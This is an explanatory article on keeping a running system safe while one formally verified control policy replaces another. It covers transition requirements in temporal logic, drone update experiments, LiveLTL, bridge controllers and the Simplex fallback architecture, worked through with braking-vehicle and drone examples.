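# Keeping an AI system safe while one verified policy replaces another

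## Why two verified policies do not make a verified switchover

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule or program that chooses a system's actions, such as how hard a car brakes, which valve a plant opens, or which command a software agent issues next. For some policies, engineers prove mathematically that the policy follows a stated safety rule. Each proof holds only for one policy and one safety rule. If the people responsible for the system later change the safety rule, for example after an accident or a new law, they need a new policy and a new proof.

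They may also have to make the change without stopping anything. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) mentions banking systems and power-plant controllers as systems that are always on, and a vehicle in traffic is in a similar position. The switchover is the whole period from the decision to replace a policy until the old one retires. The handover is the moment during the switchover when control passes from the old policy to the new one.

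Proving that each policy is safe does not prove that switching between them is safe. This is true even when both proofs are correct and the new policy takes over the moment the old one stops.

### What a safety proof covers

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, a family of approaches to AI safety that dates from 2024, a guarantee depends on three components. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable; in practice it states what the system must never do or must always eventually do. The world model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, used to work out the consequences of each action. The verifier checks the policy against the specification inside the world model and, if it passes, issues a proof certificate that other people can audit. The framework is meant for AI, but engineers have long reasoned in the same way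 about robots, trains and aircraft, and the clearest results come from those fields.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes a safety claim as

P → [α]Q

Here α stands for the policy and the world model running together, P is a condition on the starting state, and Q is the safety rule. The formula reads: if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α. (A run may stop at any moment, so "after every run" takes in every moment along the way.)

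The precondition P is easy to overlook. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves that a following car will not hit the car ahead if it obeys Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of distance and braking rules for self-driving cars. The theorem's preconditions are that the cars are in the right order on the road, the limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time are positive, and the follower is already at a safe distance. The theorem does not guarantee safety for a car that starts too close, even if it follows the rules from then on.

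The certified set of a policy is the set of states from which a proof shows that the policy will keep its specification for all future time. It is usually smaller than the set of states that meet the specification now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. They also point out that safe sets depend on the controller as well as the physics, so changing the policy can change the set's size and shape. The largest set that any policy could achieve is called the viability kernel.

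### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight towards an obstacle at speed v and is a distance x away from it. The vehicle cannot steer, but it reacts instantly and can brake at up to 4 m/s². The old specification requires it to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle at all times, and the amended one raises this to 5 m.

Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres. So x − v²/8 is the distance that would remain if the vehicle braked fully from now until it stopped. Call this the stopping gap. Suppose the old policy drives freely while the stopping gap exceeds 2 m and brakes fully once it falls to 2 m, and the new policy does the same at 5 m. The certified sets are then:

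- old policy: x − v²/8 ≥ 2
- new policy: x − v²/8 ≥ 5

With these brakes, no policy could have larger sets. Hobbs and colleagues derive a set of the same form for a car approaching a wall, with a maximum braking rate of 1 and no margin. The proof by Strauss and Mitsch also depends on stopping distances of the form v² divided by twice the braking rate.

Both sets depend on the world model's braking figure of 4 m/s². Suppose the brakes have worn and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². From 12 m/s it now needs 144/6 = 24 m to stop. At a distance of 21.5 m it is still inside the old certified set (21.5 − 18 = 3.5, which is more than 2), but it will hit the obstacle at nearly 4 m/s. The certificate is still correct, but only for a vehicle that can brake at 4 m/s².

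This happens in experiments too. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports tests of a learned policy behind a shield, a component, derived from the specification, that blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions. The tests varied the braking force and the mass but left the shield's values for them unchanged. Collisions followed, mostly at low braking force and high mass. Correcting the shield's values eliminated collisions across the whole range, but the shield had to intervene more often where the brakes were weak.

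Platzer makes the same point when he jokes that renaming his theorem prover's bouncing-ball file as a car file, and then proving it, makes no car any safer. The bouncing-ball model does not even fit a real bouncing ball, because it leaves out the speed lost at each bounce. According to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), every model deviates from the real system to some extent. The paper's remedy is a monitor that compares measurements with the model while the robot runs and triggers a safe action, such as stopping, when the two disagree. Such a monitor can detect that a proof no longer applies but cannot make it apply again.

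A switchover involves two certificates, which may rest on different world models. If engineers measured the brakes again before verifying the new policy, the real vehicle may match the new model but not the old one. The old policy's certificate would then not apply to the vehicle that policy is still driving.

### Where the two proofs fail to meet

In a second case, the brakes are not worn, both models are right, and both proofs are sound. The amendment arrives while the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s, 21.5 m from the obstacle. Its stopping gap is 3.5 m, which satisfies the old rule with 1.5 m to spare. The vehicle also satisfies the new rule for the moment, because 21.5 m is far more than 5 m. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the 5 m line about 2.1 seconds later, still moving at about 3.5 m/s, and stops 3.5 m from the obstacle.

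A cleverer new policy would not help, because the stopping gap cannot grow while the vehicle moves forward. Suppose the vehicle brakes at rate b for a short time dt. The distance x shrinks by v·dt, and the braking distance v²/8 shrinks by (b/4)·v·dt, so the gap changes by −v(1 − b/4)·dt. It stays constant at full braking (b = 4) and shrinks at any lower rate. A vehicle that has a gap of 3.5 m now can therefore reach 5 m only by first breaking the new rule and then backing away.

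The shortfall is small, since the vehicle would have been fine 1.5 m further back or half a metre per second slower. But at every speed, the same problem arises in any state where the stopping gap is between 2 m and 5 m. The old policy can enter these states at any time, because the old proof does not rule them out.

A check that looks only one step ahead would miss the problem. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a method for updating policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), counts an action as safe if it guarantees that the next state is safe. It certifies a region of policy parameters where every policy chooses safe actions, so an update that stays within the region stays safe on the original task. This is useful while the rule is fixed. Here, with "unsafe" meaning closer than 5 m, every action available to the vehicle at 21.5 m would pass, because the vehicle would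 still be about 20 m away a tenth of a second later.

Platzer's notation makes the missing piece easy to find. Write α for the old policy at work in the world and β for the new one. The two proofs establish P₁ → [α]Q₁ and P₂ → [β]Q₂. A switchover with a single handover is a run of α followed by a run of β, written α; β. One of the basic rules of the logic is that [α; β]Q is equivalent to [α][β]Q. So if the new rule is to hold after the handover, every run of α must end in a state from which every run of β keeps Q₂. The second proof supplies this only for states where P₂ is true. Joining the proofs therefore takes a third statement:

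P₁ → [α]P₂

This means that every state in which the old policy may leave the system satisfies the starting condition of the new proof. Neither of the first two proofs contains this statement, and it is false in the example, because the old policy maintains a stopping gap of 2 m and P₂ requires 5 m. If the amendment had instead reduced the gap from 5 m to 2 m, the statement would have been true and the certified sets would not have been an obstacle. The problem arises when the new certified set excludes states that the old policy can reach. Tightening a rule is the obvious cause, but replacing the policy under an unchanged rule can also cause it, because certified sets differ from policy to policy.

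Engineers can sometimes join two proofs by choosing the state in which one takes over from the other. Strauss and Mitsch prove one theorem for cars driving in the same direction and another for cars driving towards each other, and they assume that a car passes from one situation to the other only by changing gear at a full stop. Switching only at a standstill would not help the vehicle in the example, which stops inside the forbidden 5 m. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes the more general point that a policy's capability can transfer to a new setting even when its safety evidence does not. The paper recommends assessing the policy together with its monitor and backup controller, and checking the handover states whenever the software around the policy changes.

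### Duties, repeated switching and mixed versions

Even when the third statement is true, the switchover can go wrong in ways that a condition on the vehicle's position and speed does not cover.

The old policy may leave duties unfinished. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a satellite orbiting Mars that must answer every measurement from its ground stations with an instruction. If an update arrives after a measurement but before the answer, a new version that starts with no record of the measurement can satisfy its own specification while the station waits forever. The usual verification methods allow this because they check each version without considering what happened before it started. A new version also cannot always take over the old one's duties. In one of the team's trials, an update to the receiver in a data-transmission protocol, the old version could leave behind nine different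 sets of open duties, and a correct new version existed for only three of them.

Control may also pass back and forth between the policies. Two steering policies might each bring a swaying vehicle back to the middle of its lane when used alone. But if control alternates quickly between them, each takes over before the other has finished correcting the sway, and the sway can grow. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) cites a proof that a system switching among stable parts remains stable if it spends long enough in each part after every switch. If it switches sooner, the stability of the parts does not guarantee that the whole system is stable.

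In a fleet, both versions may be on the road at once. In Strauss and Mitsch's proof for two cars approaching each other in one lane, both cars are responsible for avoiding the collision, and the safe distance assumes that both brake at no less than an agreed rate. Suppose the new version assumes harder braking from the oncoming car than the old version provides. Two cars running the same version are safe together, but an old car and a new car can collide, because the world model in each proof assumes that the other car runs the same version.

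### The order of work

The first step is to write a transition requirement, which states what must hold between dropping the old specification and adopting the new one. For example, a vehicle with a stopping gap of 3.5 m cannot follow the instruction "keep at least 5 m away", so somebody has to decide what it should do instead. The later steps have to meet the transition requirement.

Engineers next add a fallback, a simple policy that is ready to take control and whose safety they establish separately from the main policy's. The fallback needs a decision module, which chooses at each step whether the main policy or the fallback acts. With both in place, the system can keep running while the new policy's proof is still incomplete. Engineers then determine which states permit a handover and switch to the new policy in one of those states. In a fleet, they then release the new policy to a growing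 share of the vehicles, keep old and new versions from endangering each other in the meantime, and stay ready to roll back (return control to an earlier policy).

Each of these steps relies on a world model that engineers have reason to trust. Many AI agents act in environments for which nobody has such a model. The method was developed for vehicles and machines, and one has to understand all of it to judge how much these agents can use.

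## Writing the requirement for the transition

The vehicle with a stopping gap of 3.5 m will be unable to obey the new 5 m rule at first, so it needs a transition requirement. Once the requirement is written, a program can search for a policy that meets it. But people have to choose the requirement, because that choice determines who bears the risk during the change.

### Always, eventually and until

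Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. Three are enough here:

- □p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later moment.
- p W q ("p until q") means that p stays true until q becomes true. If q never becomes true, p stays true forever. (A stronger version, written U, also promises that q will come.)

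The vehicle's old rule is □(x ≥ 2). A rule such as □(request → ◇grant) requires a grant to follow every request, with no limit on the delay.

The distance rule is a safety property, which means that if the vehicle breaks it, an observer can identify the moment when it happened. The grant rule is a liveness property, because the grant might still come and so an observer can never identify a moment when the system broke the rule. Update methods treat the two kinds of property differently, which determines what happens to unfinished work.

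### The dynamic controller update problem

One cautious way to change a running system is to wait until the affected components are idle. In *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* (2016), Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues objected that automatic update methods of the time made a very strong assumption, that the running system would reach a safe state by itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Actualización dinámica de controladores de eventos discretos* (2020), Nahabedian adds that the system's surroundings may prevent this and that waiting is often undesirable anyway. The team instead computes a policy that steers the system to a state where the change can happen.

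The method models the system and its surroundings as a finite-state machine that moves between states through events. The policy controls some events, such as a command to fly to the next cell of a map, but not others, such as the arrival there. A synthesis program searches for a policy that meets the specification however the uncontrolled events turn out.

Four extra events mark the stages of an update:

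- hotSwap: the new policy takes control. This is the handover.
- stopOld: the guarantee of the old specification ends.
- startNew: the guarantee of the new specification begins.
- reconfig: the system changes its own parts or its map of the surroundings, for example by loading a new camera module.

The new policy triggers stopOld, startNew and reconfig, but it cannot affect when hotSwap happens. The handover and the change of rule are therefore separate events, so a new policy can take control and keep following the old rule for as long as necessary.

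Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, apply the method to drones. Write Old for the condition that the old specification imposes at every moment, New for the whole new specification, and T for the transition requirement. A correct update must then meet four conditions:

1. Old W stopOld
2. T
3. □(startNew → New)
4. □(hotSwap → (◇stopOld ∧ ◇reconfig ∧ ◇startNew))

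The old rule must hold until the policy announces the rule's end, the transition requirement T must hold throughout, and the new specification must hold from its announced start. The policy must also never get stuck or block an event outside its control. After a handover, all three remaining events must eventually happen. This prevents the system from postponing the change forever, but it sets no deadline. If the people responsible want the new rule in force within a minute, they have to include that deadline in T.

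The synthesis program also has to compute a function, f, that uses the old policy's state to set the new policy's starting state. Zudaire and colleagues show why with a delivery drone that takes packages from A and B to C and another package from C back to A. The drone keeps flying while the program computes the update. If the program finishes before the drone reaches C, the drone has two packages on board. If it finishes later, the drone has already unloaded them and is carrying a third. Nobody knows in advance which will happen, so f must supply a starting state for every state the old policy can be in, and the new policy must be able to continue from each of those starting states.

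A second function, g, does the same for the model of the surroundings, and the engineers have to supply it. In another drone example, the new map lacks some of the old cells and divides one old cell into two. The drone may change maps only while it is in a cell that both maps cover.

A careless choice of starting state can be dangerous even if both sets of rules are sound. *Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes*, by Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, studies an oncology workflow from Danish hospitals. A doctor prescribes a medicine and signs the prescription, and then a nurse either gives the medicine or records that they do not trust the prescription. A new regulation forbids doctors to prescribe while test results are waiting to be examined. The old workflow never recorded whether results had arrived. If each patient's case moves to the matching state of the new workflow, the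 record shows no unexamined results, although there may be some. It is safer to start every case as if unexamined results might be waiting.

### Choosing what holds in the gap

The four conditions leave T open. Its main job is to govern the time around stopOld and startNew, and there are four broad choices.

Most updates in these studies begin with the requirement that one of the two rules must always be in force. Let OldStopped be true from stopOld onwards and NewStarted be true from startNew onwards. The requirement is then

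□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

The new rule has to start before the old one stops, so that at least one rule always applies. Writing this requirement takes no knowledge of the particular system, which is why Zudaire and colleagues call it the standard requirement. Meeting it does require at least one reachable state in which both rules can hold, because the policy has to signal startNew while the old rule still applies.

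The policy may have to delay the change until it reaches such a state. Suppose the delivery drone's new rules give the packages different destinations and forbid it to carry all three at once, and the handover comes when the drone is on its way to C with two packages. If the new rules started immediately, the drone would arrive at C with two packages it could no longer unload there and a third to collect. The synthesised policy therefore takes control at the handover but follows the old rules until the drone has unloaded both packages at C and picked up the third, and then switches to the new rules.

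A transition can keep a rule in force at every moment and still have an unacceptable outcome. Nahabedian and colleagues also update a procedure in which experts evaluate hospital doctors, changing the experts from unpaid to paid. The standard requirement permits the change at any point, so the hospital might pay experts who had agreed to work for nothing. The team added a clause to T that rules out payment for reviews that arrived before the new rules started.

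A stricter option is to keep both rules in force for a definite period, such as until an inspector has confirmed that the new policy works. This protects people who rely on the old rule and have not yet heard of the change. If the amendment only tightens a limit, the old rule adds no further restriction, since a vehicle that stays at least 5 m away also stays at least 2 m away. Following both rules becomes impossible when they require incompatible actions. The delivery drone can satisfy both sets of rules while it is in the air between B and C. Once it lands at C, the old rules require it to unload before it leaves and the new rules forbid it to unload there.

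Sometimes the system has to spend time under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and T then contains a special restriction for that time. In the hospital, the safe course is to examine any waiting results during the change. Neither workflow permits this, because the old one has no such step and the new one allows an examination only after it has recorded the arrival of results. The team requires that once the old rules stop, nothing may happen except an examination of tests, after which the new rules start. A special restriction like this can handle transitions that the standard requirement cannot, but it protects only against problems its author anticipated.

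The remaining choice is to set T to "true", which imposes nothing. This is a useful first test, because if even this version has no solution, no transition requirement will help. Nahabedian and colleagues ran this test on the hospital workflow and found that an update existed. They also found that this choice of T allowed a nurse to give the patient medicine that no doctor had prescribed, after the old rules stopped and before the new rules started. The sequence satisfied every other condition in the list because neither set of rules applied when the nurse gave the medicine.

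A requirement can also be too strict for any policy to meet. Nahabedian and colleagues tried one that would let the new hospital rules start only in cases where no doctor had yet written a prescription. Once a doctor has written one, that fact can't be undone, so the new rules could never start for that patient, and no update can work for every patient. Finding this out during synthesis is much better than finding it out when a patient's case is stuck between two workflows.

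How strict T should be also depends on why the rule is changing. Nahabedian's thesis distinguishes emergencies from planned changes. An emergency calls for an update as soon as possible, with few restrictions that could delay it. In a planned change, such as one on an assembly line, the owners may want pending tasks finished first.

### Two no-fly zones that leave no common ground

Zudaire and colleagues give an example in which the standard requirement fails completely. A drone patrols a small area divided into six cells, two across and three down:

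| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |

The old mission is to keep visiting cells 0 and 4 and never enter the right column, where other vehicles or people may be working. The new mission, which arrives mid-flight, is to keep visiting cells 3 and 5 and never enter the left column.

Under the standard requirement, the drone must announce startNew while the old rule is still in force. The old rule keeps it in the left column, which is the new no-fly zone, so the drone would break the new rule as soon as it announced startNew. If it crosses to the right column first, it breaks the old rule before it has announced stopOld. Unlike the delivery drone, this drone cannot solve the problem by waiting, because the old rule never allows it into a cell that the new rule accepts.

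If T imposes nothing, an update exists. The drone signals stopOld in the left column, crosses over, and signals startNew on the right. Between the two signals, it may fly anywhere, including over people in either zone, for any length of time, provided that it eventually starts the new mission.

The solution is a corridor. Zudaire and colleagues let the drone cross only along the bottom row:

□(OldStopped → ((At.4 ∨ At.5) W NewStarted))

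The drone must be in cell 4 or cell 5 from the moment the old rule stops until the new rule starts. The formula also affects what the drone does before the old rule stops. If the amendment arrives while the drone is in cell 0, the drone cannot announce stopOld there, because cell 0 is outside the corridor. It has to fly down to cell 4 under the old rule, stop the old rule, cross to cell 5, and start the new one. The synthesis program works out this sequence from the formula.

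The old rule protects people in cells 1 and 3 until it stops, and the corridor then protects them until the new rule starts. After that, the drone can enter their cells, so they must have left by then. Cell 5 must be empty before the old rule stops. The formula cannot ensure that anyone leaves. If people need time to leave, the requirement needs another event, such as a signal that the cell is clear, and a clause that forbids stopOld before that signal.

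### The test flights

Zudaire and colleagues tried four mission changes. A laptop on the ground computed each update while the drone continued its old mission, then sent the update to the drone.

| Change of mission | Aircraft | Cells | Time to compute first mission | Time to compute update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and no-fly zones | real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Patrol to search for a red object | real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |
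| Smaller mapping area after high battery use | simulated plane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Fire lookout to close inspection | simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |

Every update took longer to compute than the mission it replaced, and the one in the fire case took more than a hundred times longer. The number of cells explains little of this, since the update with 48 cells took about eight times as long as the one with 1,251. Both simulated missions used a technique that steps through the cells one after another, so the program never has to represent each cell separately. Memory was not an obstacle in any test, since the largest update needed 54.6 MB.

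These times are acceptable for a patrol drone, which can safely continue its old mission for half a minute, but they are too long for the vehicle in the running example. At 12 m/s, the vehicle covers 89 m in 7.4 seconds, and the obstacle is 21.5 m away. For a system like that, engineers have to compute the transition in advance or have something else ready to take control.

The flight with the two no-fly zones used a looser requirement than the corridor. During the gap, T kept the drone away from two physical obstacles but did not confine it to a crossing strip. The drone signalled stopOld inside the new no-fly zone and startNew only after leaving it, which the team describes as much later. This was reasonable for a test with a small quadcopter at a height of 1.5 m, but the requirement protected only the drone and would not have protected people working in either zone.

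In the fire-monitoring test, the drone had been watching for smoke from two places, turning slowly on the spot at each. The new mission was to inspect one area closely. The transition requirement, T, forbade movement and sensing commands between the two missions and required the drone to reset its list of cells before the new mission started, so that it would not skip any. The handover came while the drone was flying to its next cell. The policy stopped the old mission immediately, but it could not reset the list in flight, so it waited for the drone to arrive. It then reset the list, started the new mission and loaded the new sensor module. Just before loading the module, it made the drone turn once more on the spot. The turn had no purpose, but the specification allowed it. A synthesised policy may do anything its specification permits, so whoever writes T has to check the formula for unwanted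 behaviour that it allows.

The tests show that the method can run on real aircraft. Zudaire and colleagues checked only informally that the flights matched the intended missions, and they used one aircraft at a time. They also assumed that loading or removing a software module happens in a single step, which they note as a limitation.

### What happens to unfinished duties

The original version of the method covered only safety properties. Missions also contain liveness properties, such as "whenever a package is available, eventually deliver it", and Zudaire and colleagues had to decide what happens to a delivery that is still open when the rule changes. They chose to let it lapse. The requirement that the old rule hold until stopOld covers only the safety part of the old specification, so the new policy may drop any pending delivery as soon as it takes control. Their reason is that an update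 must sometimes be able to abandon a task. If a duty should survive, the author can add it to T:

(available → ◇deliver) W stopOld

Every package that becomes available before stopOld then still has to reach its destination, even if that happens long afterwards.

Finkbeiner and colleagues start from the opposite default. Their logic, LiveLTL, derives what the new system has to finish from the old specification, the new specification and the history of the old system up to the update. It follows three principles: the old specification creates no new duties after the update, the new system must fulfil every duty that was open at that point, and every inherited duty can be completed in finite time.

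LiveLTL cuts off every "always" in the old specification at the moment of the update and leaves every "eventually" in place. For example, the satellite that must answer its ground stations follows the rule □(measurement → ◇instruction). After the update, this rule doesn't apply to new measurements. A measurement that arrived before the update has already triggered its own "◇instruction", so the new system has to send that instruction if the old one hasn't. A robot whose old task was to visit a place again and again, □◇visit, has to make at most one more visit. A prohibition such as "never enter this zone" lapses completely because it contains no "eventually".

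LiveLTL handles the two kinds of "until" differently, which could surprise someone writing a specification, since few readers of an ordinary specification would notice which kind it used. Suppose the old rule is to keep a valve shut until the pressure falls. The strong version requires that the pressure eventually fall, and LiveLTL passes this duty to the new system, so the valve stays shut until then. The weak version, W, doesn't require the pressure to fall. LiveLTL treats it like an "always" and ends it at the transition, so the new system may open the valve at once unless its own specification forbids this.

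Finkbeiner and colleagues build an obligation monitor along with the original system. The monitor is a small state machine that follows the system's inputs and outputs and keeps a current list of the duties the system has yet to fulfil. When engineers update the system, they can read the list and synthesise a new version for exactly those duties. Without a monitor, they can ask for a universal update, a single new version that is correct whichever duties the old one left unfulfilled.

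A universal update existed for 17 of the 21 changes the team tried, including all nine changes to robot missions. Two of the four failures involved an arbiter, a program that decides which client may use a shared resource. The new specification forbade the arbiter to grant access to a client that had not requested it. In some states of the old system, a request was still waiting to be granted. The new version starts with no record of earlier requests, so granting that one would have violated the new specification. Each specification could be satisfied by itself, and the conflict arose only because the new version had to grant requests made before the update. An engineer could resolve it by counting those requests as requests under the new specification.

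Accounting for the transition does not change the theoretical complexity bounds, which are the same as for checking or building a system from scratch. Checking a given new version against a LiveLTL specification is PSPACE-complete in the combined length of the two specifications. Roughly, the memory required grows as a polynomial in that length, and the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve within such a limit. Building a new version automatically is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. In the trials, the satellite update that added a ground station took 17.23 seconds with inherited duties and 16.26 seconds without them.

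In LiveLTL, the old prohibitions end at the moment the new specification begins, and there is no separate place to write a corridor. The patrol drone would therefore have no correct update from the left column unless somebody wrote the crossing into the new specification. The drone method can express the crossing but drops open duties without warning. Where people or other machines are waiting for an answer, the LiveLTL default is safer, because synthesis fails if the new system cannot fulfil an open duty, and engineers find out before the update. A team that uses the drone method can get much of the same protection by finding every "eventually" in the old specification and adding to T those that should survive.

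### Bridge controllers

*Dynamic Update for Synthesized GR(1) Controllers* (Amram, Maoz and colleagues, 2022) solves the update problem by computing a bridge controller, a policy that leads the running system from the old specification to the new one without stopping it. The paper uses GR(1), a restricted class of specifications. Besides safety rules, a GR(1) specification contains requirements of the form "if these events keep recurring in the surroundings, the system will keep repeating those actions", which suits patrols and repeated deliveries. Because of the restriction, synthesis takes far less computation than it does for temporal logic in general. Zudaire and colleagues, who use the same class, note that a program can solve such problems in polynomial time.

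Amram and colleagues prove that their method is sound, meaning that any bridge it produces gives a correct update, and complete, meaning that it will find a correct update if one exists. If the method finds none, engineers know that a better search would not help and that they have to change the specifications or the definition of a correct update. The team built the method into Spectra, an environment for synthesising and running such policies, and tested it on benchmark specifications. They report that dynamic updates were efficient and effective. A benchmark can measure how quickly a program finds a bridge, but whether the bridge leads through acceptable states still depends on what the specifications require.

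### A vehicle parked 3 m from the obstacle

Suppose the braking vehicle is stopped 3 m from the obstacle when the required margin rises from 2 m to 5 m. It complied with the old rule but now violates the new one, even though it has not moved.

If engineers simply install the new policy, the vehicle will stay stopped at 3 m indefinitely, because that policy brakes fully whenever the stopping gap is 5 m or less. The policy's proof does not apply, because 3 m lies outside its certified set. A requirement that the new rule start at the moment of handover cannot be met either, because the vehicle would break the rule immediately.

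The standard requirement has a solution here if the vehicle can reverse and the world model includes reversing. The old 2 m rule stays in force while the vehicle backs away to 5 m, where both rules hold, so the policy can announce startNew and then stopOld. With the no-fly zones, no position satisfied both rules. When a limit is tightened, such a position always exists, because every position that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one. The vehicle must still be able to reach it.

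But the standard requirement is too generous. Until the new rule starts, the vehicle may do whatever the old one permits, which includes creeping forward to 2 m before it retreats. So T needs a second clause. Let v be the speed towards the obstacle, negative when the vehicle reverses, and b the braking rate, with a maximum of 4 m/s² as before:

□(¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted) ∧ □(hotSwap → ((v > 0 → b = 4) W NewStarted))

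From the handover until the new rule starts, the added clause requires the vehicle to brake fully whenever it is moving towards the obstacle. A parked vehicle may therefore stand still or reverse, but it cannot set off forwards, because it would be moving towards the obstacle without braking. Since the update conditions require startNew to happen eventually, the vehicle cannot stand still forever and has to back away by at least 2 m.

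The same formula covers the vehicle that was travelling at 12 m/s with a stopping gap of 3.5 m. It must brake fully, which keeps the stopping gap constant, so it comes to rest 3.5 m from the obstacle. It then reverses 1.5 m and starts the new rule. Any vehicle whose stopping gap is between 2 m and 5 m at the handover never comes closer to the obstacle than that gap. A vehicle with a stopping gap of 5 m or more can start the new rule immediately and never has to follow the added clause.

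This requirement needs a speed limit for reversing, a rule about what is behind the vehicle, and a deadline before anyone uses it. At half a metre per second, the parked vehicle takes four seconds to reverse 2 m, so a deadline of 30 seconds would be ample. If another car is 1 m behind the vehicle, no policy can meet the requirement, and a person has to decide whether to have that car moved or let the vehicle stay parked at 3 m as an exception to the new rule.

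## Choosing and verifying the fallback

The braking vehicle would reach the obstacle before a program could compute the transition, so it needs a fallback that engineers have prepared and verified in advance. The Simplex architecture, which was developed for replacing software in running systems, is a common way to combine a fallback with a main policy.

### An architecture for upgrades

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that improved a production process and demonstrated the improvement on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left the company, and the last attempt to modify the code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars. Outdated software often stayed in use in factories and defence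 systems for similar reasons.

The standard protection against faults in critical systems made upgrades even harder. These systems ran copies of a program on several computers and used the majority output. Voting cannot catch design errors, because every copy shares them. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the upgrade has no effect because the old majority outvotes the new software. If they upgrade a majority and the new software has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

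Simplex instead uses analytic redundancy, in which two programs may produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin, either of which can supply the oxygen that passengers need. An elaborate new policy can likewise run beside a simple trusted one even when the two disagree, because the computer checks whether the physical system stays within its limits.

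The team demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright that falls if the control software makes a serious mistake. Audience members could change the software while it was balancing the rod and insert any application-level bug. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve control performance but not degrade it. A second prototype used three computers and tolerated sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a plasma process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

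### What engineers have to prove

Simplex has three parts, and Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, define what each must do:

- The fallback has a certified set. If it takes control in any state in that set, the system keeps its safety rule from then on. Its code must also be free of errors.
- The decision module lets a command from the main policy through only if the system will remain safe afterwards.
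- The main policy needs no proof. It may contain bugs or unsafe logic.

The fallback and the decision module must also run on time in every control cycle, because even a correct program can't keep the system safe if it runs too late.

The decision module keeps the system inside the fallback's certified set, so the starting condition of the fallback's proof is true whenever the fallback takes over. This is the statement that was missing when two separate proofs had to be joined, and engineers can know it is true without studying the main policy. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that developers can change the main policy without repeating the safety verification, but should still have some confidence in that policy, because runtime assurance is meant to add to that confidence and cannot replace it.

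Some designs do not require the fallback to be verified in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) presents one that checks the fallback at run time instead.

### Finding the certified set

For the braking vehicle, the certified set follows directly from the formula for stopping distance, but few systems have such a convenient formula. For a linear system, where the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and commands, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, a quantity comparable to energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the fallback is in control.

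Suppose a drone must stay within 2 m of the centre line of a corridor. Let y be its sideways displacement from the line in metres and w its sideways velocity in metres per second. The fallback accelerates the drone sideways at −y − w m/s², which pulls it back to the line and damps its motion.

This fallback is stable, meaning it eventually brings the drone back to the line from any starting state. But *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that stability is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If the drone is crossing the centre line at 4 m/s when the fallback takes over, it drifts about 2.2 m from the line before turning back, which breaks the rule.

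A first candidate for the Lyapunov function is V = y² + w². Under the fallback, V changes at the rate

2yw + 2w(−y − w) = −2w²

which is never positive. A drone that starts with V at or below some value therefore stays at or below it. The largest such region inside the corridor is y² + w² ≤ 4, a circle on a graph of y against w. The circle is a certified set, and it allows the drone to cross the centre line at up to 2 m/s.

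The function V = 5y² + 2yw + 2w² certifies a larger set. It changes at the rate −2(y − w)², so it also never increases. The region V ≤ 18 is an ellipse that just touches the limits at y = 2 and y = −2. It covers 50% more area than the circle and includes crossings of the centre line at up to 3 m/s. No ellipse centred on the target gives this fallback a larger certified set within these limits. The drone could cross at nearly 3.7 m/s and still stay within 2 m, so even the best ellipse leaves out some safe states.

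For larger systems, a computer does the search. Abdi and colleagues describe the standard method, which writes the Lyapunov function as V = xᵀPx, where x is the list of state variables and P is a matrix. An optimisation program looks for a fallback and a matrix P for which V always decreases and every state in the ellipsoid V < 1 satisfies all the safety constraints. Engineers have used the method for problems as complicated as automated F-16 landings.

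The constraints have to include the motors' limits. Inside the larger ellipse, the drone's fallback may require a sideways acceleration of up to 3.2 m/s². If the motors can supply only 2 m/s², the ellipse has to shrink until the fallback never requires more than that, and the permitted speed at the centre line falls from 3 m/s to 1.9 m/s.

The size of the certified set determines how often the fallback interrupts useful work. Suppose the main policy takes the drone across the centre line at 2.5 m/s. A decision module that uses the ellipse can allow this, but one that uses the circle has to intervene, even though the drone and its fallback are the same. Including states from which the fallback cannot recover is worse, because the decision module may then leave the main policy in control for too long.

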